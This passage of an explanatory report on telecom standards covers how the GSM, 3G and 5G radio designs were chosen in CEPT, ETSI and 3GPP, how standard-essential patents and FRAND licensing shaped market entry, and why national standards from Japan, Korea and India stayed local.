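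Samsung, Qualcomm, Nokia and Intel were among the supporters of LDPC. Its decoders can process many bits in parallel, so they handle high speeds well. Huawei led the campaign for polar codes, which work well on short messages. Ericsson and LG were among the companies that still saw a role for turbo codes. The two big Nordic manufacturers, Nokia and Ericsson, therefore began in different camps, as did the two big Korean ones, Samsung and LG.

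The radio working group made the decision over two meetings. In Lisbon in October 2016, delegates chose LDPC for large blocks of user data and left smaller blocks open. In Reno the following month, they extended LDPC to the smaller blocks and chose polar codes for the control channels, which carry short messages telling a phone when and how to transmit. Delegates did much of the bargaining through "ways forward", brief proposals whose sponsors sign up as many companies as they can. Such a document may be decisive, but it looks much like any other in a contribution count.

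The Chinese company Lenovo supported LDPC in Lisbon and the polar proposal in Reno. When Lenovo's positions became widely known in China in 2018, internet users accused it of betraying Huawei. Lenovo's founder defended the company in an open letter, and Huawei publicly thanked Lenovo for its support. Lenovo had apparently judged each question by what suited its own products, as companies in 3GPP usually do, but many people in China had expected it to act as part of a national team.

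Turkey had the inventor of polar codes but no manufacturer large enough to campaign for them. Huawei's engineers developed the idea, its delegates presented it, and its partners co-signed its proposals. This got an important Turkish invention into 5G, but the Turkish government had no visible part in the decision.

### Is a company's influence its country's influence?

Governments often speak as if committee leadership posts bring influence. In March 2025, 3GPP members meeting in Incheon elected a Samsung engineer to chair the radio plenary and an LG researcher as a vice-chair of the plenary for services and system architecture. South Korea's science ministry announced the result, and Asia Business Daily's *Korea Produces First Chairperson for 3GPP Technical Plenary* treats it as a gain in national influence over 6G.

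Some of Samsung's other posts are harder to identify as Korean because they went to staff at its foreign research units. An engineer at its Beijing research institute is a vice-chair of the base-station interface group. A vice-chair of the radio protocols group came from its American research unit, according to Mobile World Live's *3GPP elects working group leadership*. 3GPP applies its regional limits to companies, so it lists the engineer in Beijing under Korea's partner body. Nokia's chair of the base-station interface group has an American phone number in the official list.

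Officials can also keep their posts when they change employers. One vice-chair of the radio plenary elected in March 2025 worked for AT&T. By the end of October the same person was at T-Mobile USA, and 3GPP recorded that the group had reconfirmed the appointment. Under the rules, an official who moves to another company needs a letter of support from the new employer and the group's agreement. AT&T had no right to fill the post automatically with another of its employees.

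Even when the people and the post stay in place, the company may not want what its government wants. In October 2020 the Swedish telecom regulator barred Huawei and ZTE from the country's 5G networks. Ericsson might have gained some sales at home, but its chief executive criticised the ban because the company feared retaliation in China, a far larger market for it than Sweden. If Sweden had wanted to use 3GPP to weaken Huawei, it could not have relied on Ericsson to help.

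A government still benefits from having such a company. Engineers who live in the country know early which designs are likely to succeed, and regulators can ask them for advice. The company also has a reason to support its government where they agree, such as on opening a particular band of spectrum. But the government can't instruct delegates in 3GPP as it can a delegation to the ITU. South Korea can probably count on Samsung to push for 6G features that Samsung wants to sell, but it would have to persuade the company to push for anything else.

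## How did the Nordic countries get their design into GSM?

GSM, the digital standard used by most of the world's second-generation mobile phones, is the strongest case of small states prevailing over larger ones in telecom. European countries settled its main features between 1982 and 1987, before companies dominated the committees. Most delegates worked for state telecom monopolies, so their governments could instruct them, whereas Sweden cannot instruct Ericsson in 3GPP.

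Many of the best-known details come from Ericsson's own company history or from Thomas Haug, who chaired the committee. *Elaboration of NMT and GSM Standards* (Manninen 2002), a Finnish historian's study based on the committee's papers, is the main independent check on these accounts. At some crucial points, however, it also relies on interviews with Haug and other Nordic participants.

### The Nordic network and the 1982 proposal

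Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden opened the analogue Nordic Mobile Telephone network (NMT) in 1981. The same phone worked in all four countries, at a time when many European states still prohibited travellers from bringing a radio transmitter across the border. The four telecom administrations had spent about ten years on the design. They published open specifications, welcomed manufacturers from any country and, according to Manninen, deliberately kept industrial policy out of the work. After two years NMT had 36,000 subscribers, or 1.6 per thousand inhabitants, compared with 0.4 per thousand for the American analogue system at the same stage.

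In June 1982 the Netherlands brought the question of a new frequency band near 900 MHz to CEPT, the conference of 26 European postal and telecom administrations. The Dutch warned that countries would fill the band with incompatible systems unless they soon agreed on a common one. The Nordic administrations supported the proposal, and CEPT set up a working group, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, which gave GSM its name. Haug, who had also led the NMT group, chaired it until 1992.

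The Dutch and Nordic administrations also wrote the group's instructions. Ericsson's *The Nordic advantage* describes two informal meetings, in Copenhagen and Stockholm, where they worked out what the group should do. Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser (2013), who all took part in the later standards work, confirm in *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication* that CEPT adopted a Dutch and Nordic action plan that November.

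According to Ericsson, Haug secured a clarification that the group had to produce only an outline of the system's basic parameters by 1986, not a complete design. Engineers could probably have finished an analogue system by then but not a digital one, so requiring a complete design would have favoured analogue. A German delegate also helped defeat a request that the group develop an interim system first. The Nordic countries had therefore done much to define the group's task before anyone compared designs.

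### What the Paris trials measured

France and Germany planned a joint analogue system but abandoned it in 1984 and sponsored four digital projects instead. Italy joined their partnership in 1985 and Britain in 1986. The Nordic countries had four candidates of their own, from Ericsson, the Swedish operator Televerket, Nokia's mobile-phone business Mobira, and Elab, a laboratory in Trondheim that had no factory.

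The candidates differed mainly in how calls shared the radio band. In frequency-division multiple access (FDMA), each call has its own frequency. In time-division multiple access (TDMA), several calls share a channel by taking turns in short time slots. Narrowband TDMA puts a few calls on each channel, and three of the Nordic candidates carried nine or ten on roughly 300 kHz. Wideband TDMA puts dozens of calls on a much wider channel. The leading wideband candidate, CD 900, carried 60 on 6 MHz. It came mainly from SEL, a German company that had become part of the French group Alcatel by the time of the decision.

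Channel width mattered because GSM was due to get 25 MHz in each direction, and analogue networks already used part of that band in several countries. Narrow channels would let an operator move its customers to GSM gradually. But only four 6 MHz channels would fit in the band, making it hard to keep an analogue network running or to divide the band between competitors.

Ericsson's *Tests in Paris* reports that Germany proposed comparing the candidate systems within the GSM group, and that a French state laboratory near Paris hosted the trials. The trials ran from mid-October 1986 to early January 1987. The laboratory had a simulator for fading, the rapid changes in signal strength that occur when a moving phone receives overlapping echoes from buildings and hills. Testers measured how much interference each system could withstand. A system that tolerates more interference can reuse the same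 frequency at a closer base station, so the testers could use these measurements to calculate each system's spectral efficiency, or roughly how many calls it could fit into a given band.

Elab's system did best. Its receiver measured the echoes and used them to improve the signal, whereas other engineers had mostly treated them as a nuisance. The result surprised outsiders but not Elab. *Inventor of the GSM system* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2004) reports that Elab's engineers had simulated the trial with their own system once the other candidates' results were public.

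The GSM group did not set out to pick a winning prototype, however. It used the results to choose between access methods. TDMA clearly beat FDMA, mainly on cost and flexibility. Narrowband TDMA then beat wideband on six of eight criteria:

- spectral efficiency
- network cost
- phone cost
- suitability for handheld phones
- technical risk
- spectrum management, which included how well a system could share the band with existing networks

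The two designs tied on speech quality and flexibility for new services. The group had added the risk and spectrum management criteria only in 1986, but without them narrowband would still have led on four of the remaining six.

Some of these criteria reflected policy as much as engineering. From early on, the group's targets required GSM to share its band with analogue networks. That suited Britain and the Nordic countries, which had such networks at 900 MHz, more than Germany, which had none. The comparison was fair by the agreed rules, which the Nordic countries had helped to set.

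The Nordic countries also had less of a technical lead than the result suggests. Manninen found that Ericsson and Televerket both concentrated on FDMA until about 1985, and that the Finnish administration still expected wideband to win in early 1986. Some narrowband designs came from outside the Nordic countries. Karlsson and Lugn's *Eight contestants*, part of the Ericsson history, counts two of the four Franco-German candidates as narrowband. Elab's system could in principle run as either narrowband or wideband.

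### From Madeira to Bonn

The GSM group met in Madeira from 16 to 20 February 1987. It agreed on a digital system using TDMA, but not on channel width. Thirteen of the 15 administrations wanted narrowband, while France and Germany wanted wideband. Manninen reports that the discussion shifted when Britain, which also spoke for Ireland, backed narrowband. Britain had joined the Franco-German partnership less than a year earlier.

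France and Germany did not dispute the test results or the finding that narrowband would meet their needs. But they had invested heavily in wideband, and it had political support at home. In Ericsson's *ERA's proposal*, Haug recalls that the French and German engineers more or less admitted that narrowband was better, but said they would lose their jobs if they went home and reported a Nordic victory. In his slides in *The Road To GSM* (2007), Haug writes more soberly that the working level in the two countries preferred narrowband and the high level preferred wideband. Both accounts come from Haug, but they are plausible because the two delegations did not challenge the evaluation.

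CEPT's procedure required unanimity, so support from 87% of the administrations was not enough. The minutes record a request that France and Germany reconsider "for the sake of European unity and the future of the GSM project". Stephen Temple, a British official, found a way for work to continue in the meantime. The group adopted narrowband as a "working assumption", so the engineers could start on detailed specifications without a formal decision. 3GPP's working agreements now serve much the same purpose.

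The same meeting chose a speech coder, which turns a voice into a compact stream of bits. Experts had wanted to develop two candidates further, one combining French and German ideas and the other British and Swedish ones, but the committee immediately picked the Franco-German coder. It may have won on merit, since the German design behind it had scored best on speech quality. But Manninen finds the decision sudden, and it gave France and Germany, the two holdouts, an important part of the standard just as the other countries were asking them to give up their radio design.

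Germany changed its position first. Ericsson's *Diplomacy required* attributes this partly to Siemens, which had not taken part in the Franco-German projects and wanted to learn about mobile technology. After a year of secret negotiations, Siemens agreed to buy thousands of base stations from Ericsson, and Ericsson could count on Siemens's support over GSM. A few days after Madeira, the German administration compared the two methods at a session in Darmstadt, where Siemens brought Ericsson's engineers as its experts. On 17 March, the German minister announced that Germany would adopt narrowband. This account of the debate comes from the winning side, but the commercial motive is easy to believe.

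France held out longer. Ericsson's *All agreed* blames Alcatel, which reconsidered after finding support for narrowband on all sides at a seminar in Brussels in April. The other countries then accepted French changes to the error correction and to the modulation, the way a radio wave carries bits. A Televerket engineer describes these as trivial improvements that the French submitted for appearances. Hillebrand and colleagues present the new modulation as a real gain because it allowed more efficient error correction. Either way, the Nordic countries gave up little, because the new modulation replaced the Norwegian candidate's method with GMSK, which Ericsson, Televerket and Mobira had all used in their candidates. The standard also included a French proposal for frequency hopping, in which a call keeps switching channels to avoid interference. Phones had to support it, but operators could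 choose whether to use it.

The Nordic countries did not sign the political agreement that secured the design they had backed. The Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987* describes a copy signed only by France, Germany, Italy and Britain, and Manninen also describes a meeting of four ministers. Ericsson's history seems to be wrong in saying that ministers or their representatives from 15 countries signed the final agreement in Bonn on 19 May 1987.

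### How the text became a market

The four governments promised commercial service by 1991, but manufacturers still needed to know that operators would have frequencies and would buy equipment. In June 1987 the Council of the European Communities adopted *Council Directive 87/372/EEC*, which obliged member states to reserve 9 MHz in each direction exclusively for the new system by 1 January 1991 and to plan for it to take over the full 25 MHz as demand grew. The reserved spectrum could hold 45 of GSM's 200 kHz channels, but only one of CD 900's. Denmark was the only Nordic country bound by the directive, since Finland, Norway and Sweden were outside the Community.

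The commitment to buy came in a memorandum of understanding that operators signed in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. Accounts differ on the number of signatories. Manninen gives the most precise count, 14 operators from 13 countries plus the British trade department. The operators promised to build networks to the common standard and open them in 1991. Temple, who led the drafting, explains in Ericsson's history that the promise to build created a market manufacturers could plan for, and the opening date gave the project momentum.

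The memorandum's voting rules also reflect where the market was. The memorandum needed signatories with 30 votes to take effect. France, Germany, Italy and Britain had 40 between them, enough to start the scheme on their own. The other Community members had 36, and the five participating countries of the European Free Trade Association, including Finland, Norway and Sweden, had 19, too few to start it without other signatories.

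Manninen considers the memorandum less demanding than its reputation suggests, because it had no legal sanctions and much of it was vague. Operators made it credible by placing orders. They invited bids on a shared set of specifications in 1988 and signed ten contracts that autumn, which Hillebrand and colleagues call the point of no return. Most commercial services opened in 1992, about a year late.

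Germany then accounted for around 90% of the GSM market in the first year and 70% in the second. It had no analogue network at 900 MHz, and its existing service was expensive and lacked cheap handheld phones, so GSM could compete easily. Elsewhere, competition between operators helped GSM spread. Sweden, Finland, Denmark and several other countries licensed new operators, and the established ones had to launch GSM too, even though their analogue networks had spare capacity. By 2000, 124 countries had adopted GSM and it had about 443 million subscribers.

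### The 1998 decision on 3G radio

ETSI took over most of CEPT's standards work after 1988 and admitted manufacturers as members, so companies cast most of the votes when it chose a radio design for the third generation. Votes were weighted by company size. Ericsson and Nokia backed W-CDMA, while Alcatel, Bosch, Italtel, Motorola, Nortel, Siemens and Sony backed TD-CDMA. Both designs let many phones transmit on the same frequency at once, and the receiver separates the calls by their codes, but TD-CDMA also divides the channel into time slots.

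The two Nordic companies, Ericsson and Nokia, were outnumbered among Europe's big manufacturers but had strong allies in Japan. NTT DoCoMo, Japan's largest mobile operator, had chosen W-CDMA for its 3G network and was working on a test system with both companies. NEC, Fujitsu, Matsushita and Mitsubishi Electric also supported the design. Hillebrand and colleagues trace its core to ARIB, the Japanese radio standards body, so calling it simply Nordic would be misleading.

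DoCoMo attended ETSI's meeting only as an observer, but its choice gave European operators a chance to share a standard with Japan. RCR Wireless reported that Telecom Italia Mobile and Germany's Mannesmann Mobilfunk changed sides in the month before the vote. Telecom Italia Mobile had recently signed an agreement with DoCoMo. According to Ericsson's *Drama at ETSI*, leading operators united behind W-CDMA at a meeting in Rome, although some would have to vote against manufacturers from their own countries. But ETSI's *Executive Summary SMG#24bis* (1998), the approved report of the Paris meeting, records that France Télécom, Deutsche Telekom and four other operators asked for another eight weeks to find a compromise.

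| Design | Indicative vote, Madrid, December 1997 | Formal vote, Paris, 28 January 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W-CDMA | 716 (58.4%) | 931 (61.1%) |
| TD-CDMA | 509 (41.6%) | 589 (38.7%) |
| Others | 0 | 3 (0.2%) |

W-CDMA needed 71% of the vote in Paris, or 1,082 votes, and fell 151 short. Even if every abstaining member had supported it, it would have reached only 65%. The TD-CDMA side could have kept blocking it, since 442 votes were enough to do so.

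The two sides settled that evening. According to Ericsson's *Capitulation*, engineers from Ericsson and Nokia had agreed that a Siemens representative would come to their room if the vote failed, and they wrote out a compromise on a conference notepad. ETSI's report supports part of this account. It names the same Siemens representative as the person who presented the proposal, on behalf of nine companies from both camps.

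W-CDMA got the paired spectrum, where phones and base stations transmit on separate frequencies. The losing side's design, TD-CDMA, got the much less valuable unpaired spectrum, where they take turns on the same frequency. T-Mobil warned at the meeting that operators with little or no unpaired spectrum might save money by using only W-CDMA equipment. According to Ericsson's history, written some years later, no European country had put the TD-CDMA part of the standard into use.

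Hillebrand, who chaired the meeting, and his co-authors write that all the ETSI members present endorsed the compromise, with no abstentions. However, according to the approved report, the Austrian operator intended to abstain because of unsettled patent claims and the possible cost of supporting two technologies. Most of the TD-CDMA camp probably settled because another ballot would have changed little and a long delay would have hurt everyone who hoped to sell 3G equipment.

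### Why the Nordic side prevailed

The trials gave the Nordic countries a much better argument in 1987 than Ericsson and Nokia had in 1998, when ETSI's radio experts reported that all the designs met the requirements. It helped that France had hosted the trials and Germany had proposed them. But France and Germany accepted the evaluation at Madeira and still refused the design, so good test results alone cannot explain the outcome.

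The coalition did much of its work long before Madeira. The Nordic and Dutch administrations had shaped the group's task, and Haug had run its meetings for four years. The four NMT countries and the Netherlands made up at most five of the 13 administrations that supported narrowband, so they needed the confidence of many others. The success of the shared NMT network must have helped. Even so, under CEPT's rules a majority could not overrule France and Germany.

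The European Community increased the pressure to decide between narrowband and wideband, but did not make the choice itself. In December 1986 its leaders called for a special effort to agree on standards for digital mobile radio, and the GSM group faced a deadline of Easter 1987. Partly for this reason, Manninen doubts that the whole project was as close to collapse at Madeira as participants remember.

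Europe probably got a single system because the large states were divided. Britain broke with its partners at Madeira. In Germany, SEL backed wideband and Siemens backed narrowband, so the government could change sides without abandoning German industry. France would then have been alone in supporting wideband. If France and Germany had stayed together, the other 13 countries could still have built narrowband networks, but without Germany, which provided nine-tenths of GSM's first-year market.

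It is less clear which Nordic organisations deserve the credit. Ericsson's history naturally gives much of it to the company's engineers and its deal with Siemens. Hauknes and Smith (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Innovation in Mobile Telecommunications*, give more credit to the state-owned operators, which invested in mobile technology for decades and whose specifications and purchases influenced which manufacturers survived. Manninen's evidence fits Hauknes and Smith's account better for the 1980s, when manufacturers were not members of the GSM group and Ericsson turned to narrowband TDMA only after Televerket had done so. By 1998 the manufacturers were in charge, and ETSI adopted the compromise that Ericsson and Nokia had drafted the night before.

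## How did patents turn a seat in the committee into market power?

The Nordic operators got the radio design they wanted into GSM, but Motorola, an American manufacturer, gained the most control over who could sell GSM equipment. Motorola said it owned far more of the necessary patents than any rival, and in 1988 the operators discovered they could not safely launch GSM without reaching an agreement with it.

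### How a patent becomes unavoidable

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years in the country that granted it. Competitors can usually find another way to do the same job. This limits what the owner can charge, since nobody will pay more for a licence than the alternative would cost.

A standard can make a patent more valuable by ruling out the alternatives. Suppose a company patents a way of correcting errors in a radio signal and persuades a committee to adopt it. Before the decision, other methods might have worked almost as well, and a licence might have been worth a few cents per phone. Afterwards, a phone that uses another method cannot communicate with the network. The patent has become standard-essential, meaning anyone who implements the standard must either license the patent or infringe it. ETSI's definition, which Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari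 quote, is based on technical rather than commercial grounds, so a patent is not essential merely because the alternative is expensive.

A company with a seat in the committee can work on the draft standard and its own patent applications at the same time. Its delegates can propose techniques that it has already patented, and they learn early where the draft is heading. The company can then amend a pending application so that its claims match the draft more closely, though only within what the original application disclosed. *Patents in Standards and Innovation* (Kang, 2014) cites research that found applicants amended the applications they later declared essential more often than comparable ones.

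The owner of a patent that a standard requires can collect royalties or trade access through a cross-licence, in which two companies let each other use their patents, often for little or no money. If manufacturers have already built products around the standard, the owner can also charge them more than the invention is worth, because switching would be difficult. Economists call this hold-up. FRAND promises, in which owners agree to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, are meant to prevent it. The threat of hold-up is greatest for interface standards and probably much weaker for test methods and management processes.

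### The fight over GSM patents

Before GSM, each of Europe's telecom monopolies wrote its own specifications and passed them to a favoured national manufacturer, which was expected to resolve any patent problems (Iversen 2001, *Patenting and Voluntary Standards*). The operators expected the same of GSM suppliers. When they invited bids for equipment in 1988, their contracts required suppliers to license essential patents free of charge within the CEPT countries and on FRAND terms elsewhere.

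The operators that had signed the GSM memorandum made up the whole European market, so a supplier that disliked their terms had no other European customer. The established European manufacturers thought the terms unfair but at first seemed unwilling to challenge them. Motorola, which had little European market share to lose, rejected them. It claimed 24 to 30 essential patents, about three times as many as its nearest rival. With tacit support from some other suppliers, it demanded separate contracts and accused the operators of behaving like a cartel.

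The design of GSM had made the operators more vulnerable to patent holders. The standard ran to about 10,000 pages because its designers wanted equipment from different makers to work together across Europe, but a more detailed specification is more likely to overlap with somebody's patent. European rules also made GSM mandatory for this market, so manufacturers could not avoid high royalties by building something else. The operators that had led the work owned relatively few patents themselves.

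Motorola traded its patents with a small group of companies that had useful patents of their own: Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel. Companies with nothing to trade found it much harder to get a licence, especially in the first years.

ETSI then tried to write a general rule. In March 1993 its members approved a policy that would require them to license essential patents by default. An owner that wanted to withhold a patent had to say so within 180 days of ETSI's starting work on the standard, before anyone could know exactly what the text would cover. American companies objected. Their trade association complained to the European Commission that the policy broke competition law, the US government took up the issue, and several large patent owners threatened to leave ETSI.

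ETSI dropped the licensing obligation in 1994. The majority that had passed the 1993 policy could not keep it, because a standards body can bind only its members, and a patent owner that leaves keeps its patents. That November, ETSI adopted a weaker policy, which still forms the basis of its rules. Members must make reasonable efforts to tell ETSI about essential patents. ETSI then asks the owner for an irrevocable promise to license on FRAND terms. If the owner refuses, ETSI has to look for another technical solution or, failing that, stop the work. The policy does not define a fair rate, and ETSI does not check whether the patents are essential.

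### Who got into the GSM market

*Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2000) uses a database of GSM's essential patents built from ETSI declarations and international patent statistics. The version published in 2002 compares the patents with the companies' technology alliances and sales. Motorola and its four cross-licensing partners together had about 85% of the market for GSM networks and phones in 1996 and were closely connected through alliances. *Knowledge positions in high-tech markets* (Bekkers and Martinelli, 2011) goes further, citing the study as showing that a single company could dictate who entered the market.

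Patents probably get too much credit for market power. Ericsson led the market for GSM networks with far fewer essential patents than Motorola, but it also had long experience with the Nordic network and a commercial agreement with Siemens. Strong manufacturers attract both customers and licensing partners, so the overlap between patents, alliances and sales does not show which came first. Being inside the group was still an advantage, and a simple example shows how large it could be.

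Bekkers and Martinelli put total royalties at about 8% of the price of a GSM phone, while Bekkers and West (2006), in *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization*, report that the leading GSM manufacturers paid little or nothing because of cross-licences. Suppose two companies each sell a phone for $100 and spend $88 on making and marketing it:

| | Outsider | Cross-licensed company |
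| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $100 | $100 |
| Cost before royalties | $88 | $88 |
| Royalties | $8 | About $0 |
| Profit | $4 | About $12 |

The cross-licensed company could cut its price to $92 and still make $4. If the outsider matched that price, it would owe $7.36 in royalties and lose $3.36 on every phone. Adding 3G would increase the outsider's loss, since Bekkers and Martinelli put the combined royalties for GSM and 3G at about 12%.

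The example leaves out the cost of obtaining the patents. If the cross-licensed company spends an extra $40 million a year on research to keep its place in the group, it has to sell five million phones a year to cover this with the $8 saving. This favours companies that are already large. Manufacturers also cannot avoid every royalty by cross-licensing. InterDigital, an American licensing company, makes no phones, so it has no need for Nokia's patents and wants cash.

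### Do companies patent for the committee?

After GSM, companies paid much more attention to essential patents. Bekkers and West compared GSM with UMTS, its third-generation successor, six years after each had its first stable specification. They started with 13,106 entries in ETSI's records and removed those for other standards and repeated filings of the same invention.

| | GSM | UMTS |
| --- | --- | --- |
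| Companies and others claiming essential patents | 23 | 73 |
| Patents that they claimed | 140 | 1,227 |

If each of the 73 owners wanted a licence from every other, they would need more than 5,000 licences. A patent pool, which sells access to several owners' patents in one package, might have reduced the number. But only seven of the 73 owners joined the UMTS pool, including just one of the ten largest. In 2002 Nokia proposed capping total royalties at 5%, but DoCoMo and three European manufacturers supported only "reasonable" licensing.

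A patent declared essential to a standard may not be. Bekkers and West cite an estimate, based on a sample of 3G patents, that only about 21% of declared patents were essential. Owners have reason to declare too many, because companies often negotiate cross-licences by counting patents, and because failing to declare a patent that turns out to be essential could cause legal trouble.

Nokia's and Ericsson's patent applications peaked in 1998 and 1999, when ETSI and 3GPP were choosing and specifying the radio design. Qualcomm had filed 199 of its 226 dated patents by the end of 1996, before ETSI chose W-CDMA. Later patents also cited Qualcomm's more often, an average of 1.5 times each, compared with 0.75 for Ericsson's, 0.33 for Nokia's and 0.11 for InterDigital's. Citations are only a rough measure of technical importance, but they suggest that Qualcomm's patents covered more of the basic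 technology, while the Nordic companies patented many of the details. The Nordic companies' burst of applications is not evidence of bad faith, because ETSI had just chosen the design they backed and they had real engineering problems to solve.

Two later studies looked at individual delegates. *Essential intellectual property rights and inventors' involvement in standardization* (Kang and Motohashi, 2015) examines whether inventors who take part in committees are more likely to obtain essential patents. An earlier version in Kang's thesis covers 30,334 American patent applications from InterDigital, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung. Kang matched the inventors with people who attended 3GPP's main radio working group between 1999 and 2009. The companies were about three times as likely to declare a patent essential if one of its inventors had attended.

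Much of that difference reflects other factors, such as the patent's subject. In Kang's fullest statistical model, an inventor's attendance would raise a patent's chance of being declared essential from 4% to roughly 6%. Nokia and Samsung patents were also more likely to become essential if they were filed while the inventor was attending than after the inventor had stopped. Citations did not rise when people joined the committee. Kang concludes that attendance helped the manufacturers bargain their technology into the standard rather than invent better technology. That is plausible, but companies also send engineers to meetings when the engineers' work is most relevant to the agenda.

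Kang and Bekkers (2013), in *Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards*, studied 77 meetings of the same working group, with 939 participants. For each week, they counted the filings of patents that companies later declared essential. Participants averaged 4.2 filings in the week before a meeting, compared with 1.3 a week in quiet periods. Among companies that sent nobody, filings rose less, from 0.4 to 0.8 a week, and the rise came during the meetings, perhaps because these companies were building on proposals they had just read online.

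The researchers then examined 14,524 patents by people who had attended at least one meeting. Filing in the week before a meeting raised the odds that a patent would become essential by about 70%. In their simplest model, the probability rose from 5.9% to 9.6%. Filing during a meeting made no clear difference. Essential patents that participants filed just before or during meetings also received fewer citations than their other essential patents, which Kang and Bekkers interpret as a sign of lower technical merit.

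Some companies probably were filing minor patents because they expected to get them into the standard. The timing alone doesn't show this, because a company will want to file before it presents an idea to hundreds of competitors at a meeting, even if its engineers had the idea months earlier. But that doesn't explain the patents' lower citation counts. Filing such patents was more common among European manufacturers that had dominated GSM than among companies that mainly sold technology to others, so Nordic companies were well placed to benefit from the practice.

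### How Korea went from licensee to patent owner

South Korea began with almost nothing to trade for foreign technology. In the early 1990s, one ministry wanted to adopt GSM for the country's digital network, but according to Kang, no established GSM manufacturer would transfer the technology, so Korea would have had to rely on imported equipment. A rival ministry favoured CDMA, which separates calls by code, and Qualcomm offered access to its patents and expertise.

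Qualcomm was then a young company that needed a large customer to prove its system, so Korea had some bargaining power. In May 1991, Qualcomm and ETRI, Korea's public telecom research institute, agreed to develop the technology together. ETRI passed what it learned to Samsung, LG and other manufacturers, and Korean operators opened commercial networks in 1996. The manufacturers paid royalties for this access, widely reported as 5.25% of the price of a phone sold in Korea and 5.75% for exports.

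Korean companies used what they had learned to join work on the next standards. Kang counted 3,916 American patent families that companies had declared essential to W-CDMA or to LTE, the 4G standard. Korean companies had fewer than ten in the mid-1990s, but by 2010 only American companies had more. Kang thinks Korean companies benefited from lacking a national 3G standard, because they had to take part in the international one early. Chinese companies put more of their effort into TD-SCDMA and acquired essential patents more slowly.

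Kang is less impressed by the quality of the patents and judges that both countries made a limited technical contribution. Samsung's position has improved since then. SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, reported in 2021 that Samsung ranked second, behind Huawei, in the number of essential 5G patents it had applied for, and that LG ranked fourth. Samsung also came second in a ranking by patent impact, behind Ericsson, while Huawei came fifth.

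Korea used competition law as well as patents. Its competition authority fined Qualcomm about 1.03 trillion won in December 2016, partly for refusing to license essential patents to rival chipmakers, and the Supreme Court upheld the fine in 2023. By then Korea had companies with patents to trade and a home market large enough for Qualcomm to take its regulator seriously.

### How a court in London came to set worldwide royalties

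ETSI left the meaning of "fair and reasonable" to negotiation, so courts eventually had to decide it. Patents are national, so a British judge can rule only on the infringement of British patents. But a company's FRAND promise to ETSI is a contract that benefits anyone who implements the standard, and it covers the company's essential patents worldwide.

The High Court in London relied on that promise in 2017, in a dispute between Huawei and Unwired Planet, a licensing company that had acquired patents from Ericsson. The court decided that reasonable companies in their position would agree on a worldwide licence, and it set the terms. Huawei could accept them or stop selling infringing phones in Britain. It objected that Britain accounted for only about 1% of the relevant sales, while most of the rest were in China. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment in August 2020.

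The British court could not order Huawei to pay for phones sold in China. Its power came from Huawei's wish to stay in the British market and from the FRAND promise, which limited what Unwired Planet could demand. Britain had no large phone manufacturer and did not need a vote in 3GPP for this influence.

Later cases showed how much the price of a licence depends on the judge's method. In a case between InterDigital and Lenovo, the High Court set a worldwide payment of $138.7 million in 2023, and the Court of Appeal raised it to $178.3 million the next year. The courts differed much more in a dispute between Apple and the patent owner Optis. The High Court set about $56 million for a worldwide licence, but in May 2025 the Court of Appeal set $502 million, plus interest, for the same patents under the same FRAND promise.

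British judges also began to intervene earlier. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal declared that a willing patent owner in Panasonic's position would give Xiaomi an interim licence while the English court set the final terms. The ruling put pressure on Panasonic to stop seeking sales bans in Germany, where courts had granted them more readily. In 2025 judges in Germany and at Europe's Unified Patent Court responded with orders meant to protect their own proceedings from such interference.

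China's courts claim similar powers. Its Supreme People's Court confirmed in 2021 that a Chinese court could set worldwide rates in a dispute between Oppo and Sharp, and a court in Chongqing did so for Oppo and Nokia in 2023. In January 2025 the EU complained to the World Trade Organization that Chinese courts were setting worldwide rates without the patent owner's consent. The EU had planned a system for assessing essential patents and royalties, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A dispute in 2026 may therefore run in London, Munich and Chongqing at once, with each side trying to get a decision first from the court it expects to favour it.

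### How strong is the case against the patent owners?

Patent royalties also fund some of the research behind standards. Anyone can read a finished specification, so a company that invents a technique but makes no phones needs royalties to profit from it. Qualcomm is the best example. It filed most of its UMTS patents long before the committee chose the technology, and later inventors cited them often. Without the prospect of royalties, it would have had less reason to develop CDMA or to teach it to Korean manufacturers. Bekkers and West, who criticise the growth in patent claims, acknowledge that licensing from Qualcomm gave LG and Samsung a foothold in a crowded market.

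Manufacturers can also abuse the system. Nagaoka, in *Licensing of Standard Essential Patents (SEPs)*, discusses "reverse hold-up", in which a manufacturer uses the technology without paying, drags out the negotiations and counts on a court to order no more than the royalty it would have owed anyway. A small patent owner may run out of money before it gets a judgment.

Researchers also disagree about whether many separate royalties add up to an excessive total. Bekkers and West cite an estimate of 20% for UMTS equipment, but adding up published rates exaggerates what companies with cross-licences pay. Iversen found that royalties in the EU never became prohibitive and that GSM remained competitive. There is therefore little evidence that patent owners made the standard too expensive to use. The evidence that they affected who could compete is stronger, because average royalties leave out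 companies that never entered the market because they lacked patents to trade.

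## Why did standards from Japan, Korea and India fail to spread?

GSM and W-CDMA both succeeded, so those two cases alone cannot show which of their features mattered. Government backing and good engineers were not enough, because Japan, South Korea and India had both when they promoted mobile standards that did not last. Three of their four standards in the table below had almost no users abroad. The fourth, Korea's WiBro, had some but lost them to LTE. The table also includes China's TD-SCDMA, which was confined to its home market too, though that market was far larger.

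| Standard | Formal result | Use at its height | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDC (Japan) | Japanese standard, 1991 | Nearly 80 million subscribers | Last network closed in 2012 |
| WIPI (Korea) | Compulsory in Korea from 2005 | More than 40 million phones | Requirement ended in April 2009 |
| WiBro (Korea) | Part of ITU's 3G family, 2007 | About a million Korean subscribers | Korean service closed in 2018 |
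| 5Gi (India) | Part of ITU's 5G family, 2021 | No commercial networks | Merged into 3GPP's 5G in 2022 |
| TD-SCDMA (China) | Part of ITU's 3G family, 2000 | More than 200 million subscribers | China Mobile moved to 4G from late 2013 |

### PDC served Japan well

Personal Digital Cellular (PDC) was Japan's counterpart to GSM. The telecom ministry and NTT, the former state monopoly, wanted one digital system for all Japanese operators and more call capacity in crowded cities. NTT's mobile business, now DoCoMo, opened the first network in March 1993. Foreign manufacturers could take part, and Ericsson and Motorola sold PDC equipment in Japan.

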